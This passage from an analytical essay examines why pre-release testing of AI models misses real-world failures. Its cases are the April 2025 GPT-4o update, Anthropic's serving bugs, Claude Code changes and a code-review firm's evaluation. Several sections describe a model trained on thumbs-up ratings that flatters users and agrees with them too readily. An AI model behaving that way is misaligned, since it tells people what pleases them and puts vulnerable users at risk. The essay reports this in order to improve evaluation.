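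The people in both studies were also playing a part, so they had no real parcel to worry about. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real sales chats between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. At several points in each chat, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and an LLM judge compared it with the real one. The simulator imitated eventual buyers well, but people who never bought resisted in 25.1% of their messages, while their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5%. The simulated versions were also nearly twice as likely as the real people to be weighing up the offer. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made its simulated customers more reluctant in general, including those based on people who went on to buy.

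A simulator that overrates every candidate by the same amount would still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the simulated users' patience helps one candidate more than the others. In Chen's data, 75% of simulated customers were still considering the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones, so a simulation would make a pushy agent look better than it is. It would also overrate the wordy government-forms assistant, because a simulated user reads all 200 words and never closes the page.

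The best check on a simulator is to run the same A/B test in simulation and with real users. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *UserArena* with two recommendation systems at a large Asian online shop. Their own simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, came closer to the real difference between the systems than the other simulators they compared. But a single A/B test covers only one pair of systems, so it can't show whether the simulator would rank other pairs correctly, especially pairs that differ only slightly.

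## Releases that passed their tests and failed with users

Simulated users can overrate a candidate model because they are too patient and too easily persuaded, but real users can overrate one too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

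### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

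Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main training signal, but 2 points lower on thumbs ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. A change that cuts the main signal's weight to 70% still leaves the frank answer 0.1 points ahead, so testing that change separately would show no problem. Two such changes cut the weight to 60%, and training favours the flattering answer by 0.2 points.

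The finished model went through four kinds of review:

| Stage | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | generally good, including those of behaviour | no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | good enough to proceed to a live test | they dealt mostly with malicious users, and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing by experts | some testers felt that the model was slightly off | sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing |
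| Small A/B test | users seemed to like the model | it lacked signals that could reveal sycophancy in enough detail |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI relied on the good test results and went ahead with the release.

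Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version called HH clearly won, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily.

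The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because managers can more easily excuse overruling vague unease than a warning about a specific fault that their own principles forbid.

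OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The original instructions told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who said that they had unintended effects. In its fuller account, OpenAI mostly blames training and doesn't estimate how much the instructions contributed.

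### What the tests measured and what they left out

Little in either account suggests that the test results were wrong. Users in the A/B test probably did like HH, and its scores for science and coding may well have been accurate. OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence that the model benefited them. People in experiments have also been less satisfied with an assistant that puts accuracy before agreement.

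The live result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had used as a reward. A model trained to earn approval should get better ratings in a live test, even if it is no more useful.

An A/B test also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the previous version, GG, was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI still went back to GG, which had a milder form of the fault, because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

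The angry reaction after release doesn't prove the A/B test wrong either, because the people who complained online were not a random sample. Most users may have enjoyed the flattery. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August, some users complained that it was cold. A company can use complaints to find possible problems, but not to determine what most users think or what is good for them.

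Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimates in an opinion piece, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that a direct test for sycophancy costs less than $10 in computing. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Writing as sjadler in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler also asked what a test would have shown and whether the restored model was really better. A score is useful only if the company also sets a limit. A fixed limit keeps sycophancy from rising gradually with every release, which can happen if the rule allows a candidate to be slightly worse than the current version. Under that rule, GG would have been a lenient standard for HH.

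OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to try some candidates on volunteers before launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up for a flattering reply, but people can stay satisfied for months with advice they can't check. The company's later method of replaying real conversations includes an audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, which might catch faults nobody had thought to test for.

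### Faults in the servers and the software

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI misjudged the model it had tested and released. A good model can also fail with users because the servers or software running it are faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run the company's models.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code.

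The third bug affected how the software chose each next token. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one. An earlier patch had hidden this bug, but engineers removed the patch because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared only with certain model setups and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

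Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on a small group first. It concedes that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Also, only 0.8% of requests were misrouted at first. Even if all of them had failed at a task that normally succeeds 80% of the time, overall success would have fallen by only 0.64 percentage points, well within the noise of a 500-question benchmark.

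An average that small can still hide a terrible experience for a few people. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each and 0.8% go wrong. If the failures were spread evenly, that would be less than one bad answer per person. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. In the extreme case, eight people would get only bad answers and the other 992 would get none, so their reports would contradict each other even though all of them were accurate.

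Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

A second set of failures, in spring 2026, came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to products including Claude Code, its programming tool:

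| Change | In effect | Result | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | users found Claude less intelligent | tests had shown a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things | it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
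| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | coding quality fell | the first evaluations were too narrow |

Anthropic's tests predicted that lowering the default reasoning effort would reduce quality slightly and increase speed a lot. The company misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed, so this was not really a testing failure. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible, and a team looking only at that behaviour could have concluded that they were content.

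The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, and found that scores on one evaluation were 3% lower with the instruction. A drop on one test out of many could be chance, but this one appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the 3% means three percentage points, a paired test would need about 700 questions to detect it reliably, again assuming that the two versions differ on 8% of questions. Anthropic had introduced the instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7, so users who noticed a decline could easily have blamed the new model.

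### Why testing the model is not enough

Users get a model together with its standing instructions, effort setting, memory, tools, client and servers, but a benchmark run through an API may include few of these. Anthropic's API was unaffected during the 2026 failures, so even an accurate test of the model through it would have missed them. Willison (2026) notes that the models themselves did not cause the failures. At Copilot, one rule about redisplaying suggestions changed how often users dismissed them, although the model stayed the same.

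Anthropic advises teams to evaluate an agent that works in roughly the same way as the one in production. But its own staff often used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, and it now wants more of them to use the exact public version. Using the public version would not have been enough to catch the idle-session bug, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, including when staff tested public versions.

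Good testing practice can hide such faults. The same guide recommends starting every trial from a clean state, so that files left over from one attempt don't affect the next. This makes results easier to compare, but it can miss faults that appear only after a session has been idle for an hour. A team therefore also needs some tests that continue old sessions, such as leaving one open overnight and then asking the model to carry on.

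No team can test every combination. Four models on three types of hardware, with three effort settings and both fresh and resumed sessions, make 72 combinations. Memory adds far more, because each user's history is different. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that testing features like memory would take a set of invented users covering the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible to complete. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A gradual release with continuous checks on live systems can cover combinations that nobody anticipated, but it exposes some users to the fault.

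### A better model that looked no better

Tests can also miss an improvement. Qodo, a start-up that makes code review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's coding evaluations gave the model one attempt at each task and did not capture its gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built an evaluation in which the model acts as an agent, and it showed progress much more clearly.

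The earliest account of this case seems to be Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents. The guide covers it in two sentences without giving scores, and Anthropic sells the model. The account is still plausible, because small gains in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99%. On a one-step task they differ by one percentage point, which most benchmarks can't detect. On a 50-step task where any error causes failure, the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 61%. Real agents can often fix their mistakes, so the actual gap would usually be smaller.

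If Qodo had required a gain on its old evaluation before adopting a model, it would have turned down a useful upgrade. The programmer Simon Willison described a similar difficulty in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), published the day the model was released. But replacing a test because it shows no improvement is risky, since a team that expects a gain can keep changing the test until it finds one. Qodo could guard against this by settling on the new evaluation in advance and checking whether it also predicts which later models help its customers.

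### What incident reports can prove

These reports are good evidence that a mechanism exists, but some support their explanations better than others. Anthropic found the code that cleared Claude's reasoning and could explain the resulting forgetfulness. It was less sure about the 2025 token bug, which it could not reproduce on Sonnet 4. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed one training change at a time, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs ratings alone would have caused the problem.

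The companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. Accounts of who knew what deserve more caution, especially when a company faces lawsuits, and the employees who spoke anonymously to the Times may have had their own reasons to do so. Outside data can help. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions in which Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Her findings fit Anthropic's explanation, although Anthropic didn't confirm all of them in its report. Logs alone aren't enough to separate the effects of overlapping changes.

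None of this gives a failure rate. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably had little to do with most of them. Nobody can calculate how many of these crises ChatGPT caused without knowing how many similar ones would have happened with another version or without a chatbot. Counting withdrawn releases would not give a rate of bad updates either, because GG was sycophantic and stayed in use.

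Companies also rarely report the launches they rightly stopped, though the Copilot team described two candidates it had held back. A collection of public failures includes cases where companies didn't act on warnings or never got any, but it omits most cases where a warning worked, and those where testers objected to a model that would have been fine.

### Whether testers should be able to block a launch

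The GPT-4o case is a strong argument for giving testers more power, because they noticed something that didn't show up in any of the metrics. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and points out that researchers and engineers are inclined to trust what they can measure. But if none of those signals measures sycophancy, even hundreds of good results provide almost no evidence about it, and one informed objection can reasonably outweigh them.

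Such judgements may be inconsistent. Lambert also observes that odd models are common and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Anthropic warns that people reading transcripts get tired, differ from one another and cover the material unevenly. Testers can also miss faults. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that anyone objected to GG before its release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 candidates pass all the numerical tests but 10 of them have a serious fault. Testers object to 7 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 good ones. If every objection is a final veto, the company rejects 18 good candidates to stop 7 bad ones. Suppose instead that each objection leads to a new test for what the testers noticed, and that this test catches 90% of faults and wrongly fails 5% of good candidates. The company would then reject about 6 bad candidates and 1 good one.

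An objection should therefore be enough to delay a launch, and the people who want to launch should have to find out what prompted the objection. The Copilot team did this when it turned the faults its staff had noticed into test cases. Even when nobody can say what is wrong, waiting is the better choice for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because a few more weeks with the old version usually do users little harm. A team with a small product has less reason to wait if it can quickly undo the change.

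Companies can also make testers' judgements more consistent. Several testers could independently read the same conversations from the candidate and current versions, without knowing which is which, and record their verdicts before anyone sees the A/B results. A company that kept these records, including for models it launched over objections, could eventually work out how often its testers were right.
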